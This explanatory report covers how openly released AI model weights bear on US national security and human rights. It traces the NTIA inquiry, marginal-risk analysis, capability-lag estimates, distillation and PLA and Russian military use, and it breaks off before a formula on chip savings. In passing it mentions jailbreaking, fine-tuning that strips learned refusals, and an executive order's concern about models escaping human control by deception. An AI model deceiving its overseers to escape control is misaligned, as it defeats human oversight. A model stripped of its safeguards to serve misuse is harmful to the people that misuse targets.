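# How openly released AI model weights affect US national security and human rights

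## What open weights are and what the US government asked about them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, instead of keeping them on company servers and selling access. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI have all released models this way, though the strongest ones now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In February 2024, the US Department of Commerce asked the public how the spread of open model weights affects US national security and human rights at home and abroad.

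### What a person can do with the file

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, software feeds the model examples (trillions of fragments of text, for a large language model) and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The weights then hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the software to run them has the model.

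A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. ChatGPT users, for example, send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back without ever having access to the weights. They do this through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests. Being open-weight also requires less than being open-source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and training code, and that some attach restrictive license terms, as Meta does with its Llama models.

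Someone who downloads a model can run it on hardware they own or rent, which is called self-hosting. The questions and answers then never reach the developer. This privacy lets a hospital use the model on patient records without sending them to another company, but it also hides a fraud ring's use of the model from the developer.

The same person can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. One benign use, described in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), is adding text from a language or culture that the original training data left out. That report comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department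 agency that ran the inquiry. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In a closed service, the model has learned to refuse some requests, filters check what goes in and out, and staff watch for abuse. Only the learned refusals are part of the weights, and more training can undo them. The staff don't come with the download, and any filters that do are separate programs that the user can leave switched off.

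Finally, the user can copy the file and pass it on, in its original or altered form. Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file to one another, with no central server to shut down.

### What the developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can see its traffic and act on it. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers with ties to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT in their operations, and that keeping the model behind an API helped make this possible. It could not have done so with a model running on the hackers' own machines. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot be sure of repairing a flaw after release, because it can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot make anyone install it.

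NTIA wrote that weights are difficult to "un-release", which understates the difficulty. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find open models, can take a file down. This deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

Some of these losses are larger than others. For refusals, the difference between open and closed models is a matter of degree, because people also get around the safeguards of closed models by wording requests to evade them ("jailbreaking") or by fine-tuning through an API where the company permits it. For recall, the difference is nearly absolute. A closed developer can withdraw a dangerous model within hours, but the publisher of an open model can't take back copies people have already downloaded, so it has to judge the danger correctly before release.

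### What hardware it takes

A model has to sit in fast memory to run at a useful speed, so the size of its file largely determines what hardware it needs. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialized machines. The smaller of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 20 billion parameters (here, another word for weights). At half a byte each, they take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold.

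Kimi K3 is at the other end of the range, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site. The file is about 1.4 terabytes, again half a byte per parameter. K3 consists of 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text. This saves computation but not memory, since the next fragment may need different ones. A Chinese technology columnist, 快刀青衣 (2026), calculated the cost for readers who hoped to run K3 at home in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. They would cost about 17 million yuan, a little over $2 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load.

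K3 is free to download, but a student or a dissident with a laptop can't run it, while a ministry, a bank or an army can easily afford the hardware. Everyone else has to use K3 through a hosting company, which can see their traffic even if Moonshot cannot. NTIA noted that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, which affects how well takedown requests and similar legal measures work. Small models don't depend on these data centers, so they can't be controlled this way.

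### The executive order and question 3d

President Biden set the inquiry in motion on October 30, 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use, it had to meet all of these conditions:

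- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels).
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that put security, national economic security, or public health or safety at serious risk.

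The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This rule and the wording about easy modification make the definition fit open weights well, because whether a model qualifies depends on what a user could turn it into.

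The size threshold fits less well. NTIA read it as a minimum of 10 billion parameters and conceded that many capable open models are smaller. When the agency reported in July 2024, it knew of no openly available image generator that large, although people were already using smaller ones to make fake sexual images of real women and children. NTIA still discussed those harms by extrapolating from the smaller models.

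The order told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president. NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in the Federal Register on February 26, 2024. In question 3d, NTIA asked how the spread of these models could "support the United States' national security interests", and how it could "interfere with, or further the enjoyment and protection of human rights" at home and abroad. Question 3 was about benefits, so the security part covered only benefits, although the human-rights part also covered harms. NTIA asked about security risks in question 2d, which covered how states and other actors might use published weights to threaten infrastructure, public health, civil rights, democracy or defense. Together, the two questions cover both the benefits and the risks for national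 security.

NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and reported on July 30, 2024. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor risks but not to restrict the models then available. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed, possibly by limiting access to new models. NTIA considered only the marginal effect of a release, meaning what it adds to what closed models, existing open models and older tools already make possible.

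NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might turn up only after its developer has released it. Nobody can recall released weights, so the government could then act only on the next model. The plan works if a danger appears in closed models some time before open models reach the same level, which is presumably why NTIA wanted the government to keep measuring that interval.

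President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That July his administration issued an AI Action Plan, available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The plan shifted federal policy on open models from monitoring them to encouraging them, and its passage on them lists benefits but no risks. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a supplier, businesses and agencies with sensitive data can keep it in-house, and academics need the weights to run rigorous experiments. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards, and it wanted America to have leading ones "founded on American values". It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and it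 told NTIA, the agency that had weighed the risks a year earlier, to help drive adoption among small and medium-sized businesses.

### What counts as national security, and what counts as human rights

NTIA did not define "national security interests" in its request, but its report and the order point to four. The first is military advantage over what the US government calls countries of concern, above all China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second is protection from attack, including hacking and biological weapons as well as armies. The third is strong alliances. The fourth is a technological lead, partly because the leading country has the most say over technical standards and over what other countries build on. A single release can advance some of these interests and harm others. An excellent American open model might win users in allied and developing countries but also reach a rival's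 military laboratories.

Human rights have a firmer standard, set by two treaties that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, freedom of expression (including the freedom to seek and receive information across borders), peaceful assembly and equality without discrimination. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes, among other rights, everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which is the right most directly at issue when a company decides who may use a powerful model. The United States ratified the first covenant in 1992 and signed the second in 1977, but has never ratified the second. China ratified the second in 2001 and has signed the first without ratifying it.

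These treaties bind states, so a man who uses a downloaded model to make fake nude pictures of a colleague does not himself breach them, though his government may if it gives her no protection. Question 3d is also broader than the US treaty duty as the US government interprets it. The government has long held that the covenant on civil and political rights does not bind it outside its own territory, but the UN committee overseeing the treaty rejects that interpretation.

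The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover both states and companies. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including businesses, through laws, enforcement and remedies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own duty. They should avoid causing or contributing to harm, check for it in advance, and try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their products. This responsibility is an expected standard of conduct that no court enforces as such, whereas the state's duty rests on international law. Open weights make the responsibility harder to meet, because the principles also expect a company to track whether its precautions work, and the publisher of a downloadable model mostly cannot see who its users are. Nearly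 everything the publisher can do for the people affected has to happen before release.

### The leading models are no longer American

NTIA wrote in 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including countries of concern. It named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as examples of developers that had published weights, but it named no Chinese company. It feared that rivals would take American models and hoped that the rest of the world would adopt them.

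This picture began to go out of date within six months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, and by August Alibaba's Qwen ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. In September 2026 Hedlin wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reported that when Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026, the model ranked fourth in the world among both open and closed models on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" for open weights.

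Some of NTIA's analysis still applies despite the change. A person in Ohio who strips the safeguards from K3 is as dangerous as one who strips them from an American model of the same ability. Other parts apply less well. An American rule against publishing weights would not stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing, and whatever influence comes from supplying the world's models now goes largely to Chinese firms. Users in the United States and elsewhere also worry about what a developer answerable to the Chinese government may have trained into the weights, a concern that hardly arose when the leading models were American.

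## How to measure the difference a release makes

People can already do most of what a newly published model lets them do. A fraudster can write convincing emails with a closed chatbot or last year's open model, and a hospital that runs one open model on its own machines may gain little from the next. Anyone judging a release therefore has to subtract what was possible without it, an approach NTIA took in 2024. This has since become harder because strong Chinese models keep appearing, and each one adds to what people can already do.

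### The method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a full version of the method one day after NTIA published its request for comment. They adapted it from threat modeling, the practice by which computer security staff work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes these steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses.
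2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the defenses that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that harm and those defenses.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

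In step 4, an analyst can compare an open model with more than one baseline, such as a web search or the same model behind an API. The API comparison needs some care because people also get past the safeguards of closed services.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 to be low. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the same ones, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, but open image models let a user fine-tune on photographs of a particular woman and give the result to people with no skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, whereas a closed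 service could have blocked the requests.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. Those six are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though their conclusions may still be correct. The evidence has not improved much. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the risk that open models add over closed ones as unclear.

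Kapoor and colleagues designed the steps to assess misuse, but the same subtraction works for benefits. A clinic that needs to keep patient records in-house gains from Kimi K3 only if smaller open models can't do the job and the clinic can pay for the hardware. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't weigh benefits against risks and misses harms nobody has thought of yet. A release-day comparison also goes out of date, since users may later fine-tune the model into something more dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

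### Small steps and a rising total

If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each release may add only a little risk while the total keeps climbing, and nobody ever has to decide whether the total is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, which raises it by about 10 percent overall. A developer can also get a large increase approved by splitting it into several releases.

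The difference a release appears to make depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models now available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Only the post-AI baseline changes over time, and once open-weight models have raised it, it can hardly fall again because nobody can withdraw them.

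Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed them to weaken their own safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. The companies reasoned that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that misuse stays level only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

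OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and concluded that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard changes over time and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

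Defenders of the method have a good reply, at least for open weights, which is that blocking an American model no better than K3 would still leave K3 available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It concedes that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep" and regards the choice as unresolved. Bengio and colleagues would keep the marginal comparison and also set a limit on total risk. This seems better, because a government needs the marginal effect to know whether stopping one release would achieve anything, and the total to know how much defense the country needs.

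### Counting the difference in months

Rival developers tend to reach the same ability eventually, so it often helps to express a release's marginal effect as time. For example, if a US company publishes a model in month 2 and a Chinese company will publish an equal one in month 8 regardless, the US release gives the public such a model six months earlier. If the Chinese company will publish in month 3, the difference is one month. Only what people do with the model in those extra months counts as the effect of the US release, whether good or bad.

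The example leaves out several difficulties. One extra month is long enough for someone to do irreversible harm. If the American model runs on a laptop and the Chinese one needs 64 accelerators, people who have only a laptop gain much more than a month. The Chinese company might also learn from the American weights and release its model sooner than it otherwise would have. Counting months also ignores whose model people get used to, which matters for American influence even if the two models come out a week apart.

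### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which withholding an AI model delays different groups by different lengths of time. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, imitate the model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders, who include the many volunteers and small organizations that maintain and protect software, may also have to look for a substitute.

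Each group finds its substitute at a random time, sophisticated adversaries at a rate of $\lambda_S$ per year and defenders at a rate of $\lambda_D$. Commey assumes these times follow an exponential distribution, so a group still searching is equally likely to succeed at any moment, and its average wait is one divided by its rate. His illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

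Access in the distant future counts for less than access now, by a discount rate $\rho$, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. A group that has to find its own substitute then gets this share of the access that an immediate release would have given it:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

At the illustrative rates, adversaries still get 73 percent and defenders 67 percent, so withholding has reduced defenders' access more. The central result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster ($\lambda_S > \lambda_D$).

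Withholding may still be the better policy. Commey defines welfare as the benefits of access minus the harm, minus a one-time deduction for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. The harm grows with adversaries' lead over defenders and includes opportunistic misuse. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly its full value.

In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, release is better than withholding when

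$$\frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_S+\rho} > \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is how much worse release would be than withholding if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do with permanent access. If $\theta$ were 0.6 (an invented figure), the threshold would be a rate of about 0.53 a year, and withholding would be worthwhile only if adversaries needed more than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. There may be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse is bad enough, withholding is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and if the benefits of access are large enough, release is always better.

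Commey gives counterexamples to the idea that release favors defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, a release adds about 3.7 times as much expected capability to the adversaries after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to both. Giving selected defenders an early copy can also fail, because they gain a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, defenders who get the model a year early have only an 11 percent chance of gaining a head start.

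Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of settings. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3 percent, withholding in 18.3 percent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Withholding was best in 7.7 percent of cases when he narrowed the ranges of the settings and 32.3 percent when he widened them, so the result depends heavily on which settings the analyst considers plausible.

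Some of Commey's assumptions are unrealistic. He assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, but the release of K3 made one available to every group at once. He also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, whereas real AI models are strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the basic version, anyone can use published weights immediately, which is untrue of a model as large as K3. When Commey added delays, immediate release beat the defender-first policy only if defenders got the AI model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. He also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries need to find a substitute. His model is therefore more useful for identifying what to find out before a release than for judging any particular release.

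### How far open models trail closed ones

A related measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open one reaching it. In 2024, NTIA received widely varying estimates of this lag. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, based on human ratings of the models' answers. Stability AI pointed to past cases, including the roughly eight months that Meta's Llama 2 took to rival GPT-3.5. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible, and the nonprofit EleutherAI said that the lag depended on funding, which a few rich backers could withdraw at any time.

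In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading closed models were less than one year ahead of open-weight models. They relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one scale.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported in May 2026 that its own tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, choosing the scores whose differences best predicted which tasks each model would solve. School examiners use the same technique to compare pupils who sat different papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which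 was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put it level with models only two months old.

V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and science, but fell far behind in hacking and on the two tests whose tasks were not public. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

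Later estimates include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the Chinese model that was probably the strongest open one when it was released in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), both by independent pseudonymous analysts, also used the Artificial Analysis index. The table compares their results with those of Epoch AI and of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used outside data on models released up to late 2025.

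| Open models measured | Evaluator | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, 2025 | UK AISI | Artificial Analysis index | 4 |
| Leading models, 2025 | UK AISI | Length of task a model can complete | up to 8 |
| Leading models, to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 on average |
| Leading models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
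| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | CAISI's own tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | CAISI's own tests | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

### Why some see the gap closing and others see it widening

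When Moonshot announced K3, which had beaten the best American models in a public contest of web page design, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Yet six weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported that the gap was widening slightly. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

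Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In the table, the same model looks closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on other measures. According to scaling01, 58 percent of that index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. UK AISI suspects that developers trailing the frontier tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open models struggle more with long tasks. Anthropic co-founder Clark sees signs of such tuning in Kimi K3, he writes in his newsletter *Import AI 465*. UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 did much worse on hacking tests than its general scores would suggest (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

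The lag grows whenever an American company releases a better model and shrinks when a strong open one arrives, so a measurement taken the week after K3 will show a smaller lag than one taken the week before. UK AISI found that the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that its direction since then depends on the test. Likewise, in the table, Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while CAISI's figure fell from eight to six between two particular models. Neither change is large enough to establish a trend.

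Another limitation of these figures is that they look backward, measuring how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open one. A company deciding whether to publish its weights needs a forecast of how long it will be before someone else publishes an equal model. The two intervals differ if the best closed models have recently improved sharply. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind closed models, but that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. By this estimate, publishing the strongest American model would have brought forward open access to that level of capability by roughly twice as long as the usual lag figures imply, although the forecast assumes that past trends continue.

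### How distillation shortens the lag

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer pays only for the answers, because the company that built the stronger model already paid for the long process of trial and error behind them. It can do this through an ordinary API, without seeing the weights. It can also have the stronger model grade the work of the model it is training, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

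In Commey's model, distillation is another route to a substitute, and the rates of separate routes add up. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a rival would need two years on average to match a model through its own research alone, and two years on average through distillation alone. If it pursues both independently, it needs one year on average. A rival can still use distillation when the weights are private if the company sells access to the model.

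It is uncertain how much of the Chinese catch-up comes from distillation. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. scaling01 notes that leading Chinese laboratories' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American laboratories' scores since about August to October 2025, despite less computing power. But he also offers explanations other than distillation: it is easier to follow than to lead, developers can tune for a public index, and he had picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3's abilities are so uneven.

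The more Chinese laboratories rely on distillation to catch up, the more time American companies could gain by policing their own APIs. If distillation contributes little, the companies would gain little time, because the laboratories would keep closing the gap by other means.

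## Use by rival militaries and the effect on US chip controls

A foreign army can obtain a published model without distilling it. A contractor can download the file from a public site, copy it to a drive and carry it to a network with no internet connection, where the developer cannot monitor or control its use. The contractor then adds military knowledge, either by fine-tuning the model on manuals and reports or by attaching a database for it to search before it answers. Finally, programmers connect it to the software that officers already use.

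A language model installed this way can translate intercepted messages, summarize reports and draft plans. Finding a tank in drone video takes a different kind of model, trained on images, which can be thousands of times smaller and run on a cheap chip aboard the drone. News reports about "AI weapons" often don't distinguish between the two.

The *Geopolitical Considerations* section of NTIA's 2024 report listed target recognition, combat simulation, signal jamming and drone swarms among the possible military uses of open models. NTIA warned that countries of concern could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially". It also acknowledged that nobody knew how much open models added to military research.

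### Llama and the limits of a license

The best-documented case with an American model is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer military questions. They reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

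Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that most models learn from. Meta had an interest in playing the case down, and the comparison is a little unfair because Meta had already done that stage of training, so the researchers didn't need trillions of tokens. A hundred thousand examples are plenty to change how a model answers, though probably too few to teach it much about war.

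Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, who had used Llama 2 in training strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta's license prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. But Meta can't enforce the license unless it learns of a breach, and it could learn of this one only because the researchers published a paper. It would then need a court with power over the PLA, and even winning there would not delete the copies. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise concluded that enforcement is difficult once a model has been released. The terms do have some force against companies with US assets or customers to lose.

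### DeepSeek and Qwen in PLA purchasing notices

Since 2025, most of the evidence has concerned Chinese models. In an October 2025 review of papers, patents and purchasing records, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Later evidence comes from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose findings appear in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The notices they describe include these:

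- **October 2024:** Zhipu's GLM models, to run on a military office network where staff could adapt them.
- **March 2025:** a training range for hackers that works with DeepSeek and offers "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- **May 2025:** sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for a PLA laboratory, to study electromagnetic and infrared signatures with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B.
- **August 2025:** a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison.
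- **January 2026:** servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- **May 2026:** DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for writing software and building agents, all on an internal network without internet access.

DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers. If so, the May 2025 request was from a PLA laboratory seeking American chips to run an American model that a Chinese company had fine-tuned.

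Open weights also let companies that cannot train a model themselves sell AI to the PLA, for example by selling servers with DeepSeek installed. Cheung and Lau found that private companies, rather than state arms makers, won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds mainly on Huawei chips.

### How much has reached the field

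A purchasing notice is evidence of what a unit wanted, and a patent or paper is evidence of what its authors had in mind. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its records existed, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The counts are also hard to interpret. The PLA's purchasing site carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, so a few dozen in six months are a tiny share of the more than four million posted, but the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear on a public site.

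Some of the claims in these documents deserve little trust. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to plan. The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" in February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, so R1 can't have been central to its design.

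PLA specialists also have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations that found unstable response times and samples too small to support firm conclusions. V3 sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments.

The evidence of actual use is stronger for desk work. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Other parts of the Chinese military are also running pilot projects. It seems safe to conclude that PLA engineers and staff use open-weight models, and that the PLA wants them for command and hacking. Nobody has publicly shown that such a model has guided a Chinese weapon in service.

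### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has no AI laboratory near the frontier, so it depends more on other countries' models than China does. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels. It reports that Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and YOLO (a family of small models that locate objects in images) for closed military systems. CSIS finds that this saves Russia the cost of building such models from scratch and softens the effect of sanctions.

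The benefit varies by type of model. On the standard nine-point scale of technological readiness, where 9 means proven in operation, the Russian military rates its image and audio processing at 6 to 9 and its language processing at only 1 to 3. Russia has therefore made the least progress with large language models, which dominate the American debate over open weights. Small image models matter more at the front, and developers have published those freely for about a decade.

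CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognize targets but no parts for an operator's control link. This is good evidence of autonomy, though hardware alone can't show whether the software was built on an openly released model. Such drones are recent. As of early June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

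In at least one case, Russian military intelligence used an open-weight model without downloading it. Its hacking group APT28 sent requests to a copy of Qwen hosted on an outside service, according to KCSI's *If You Can't Beat Them, Steal*. The service's operator could have cut off the group's access.

There is too little public evidence to conclude whether the Iranian or North Korean military uses open-weight models. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reports that both countries are studying how Russia and Ukraine use AI weapons, and that Chinese manufacturers work with Iranian drone units. Neither finding shows that either country uses any particular open-weight model.

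### What a published model saves in chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow its development of military AI. NTIA argued that published weights could let countries of concern get around these controls, because they would need fewer chips to obtain a high-performing model. A country that downloads the weights doesn't need chips to train the model, but it still needs them to run it.

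A common approximation for the amount of arithmetic is:

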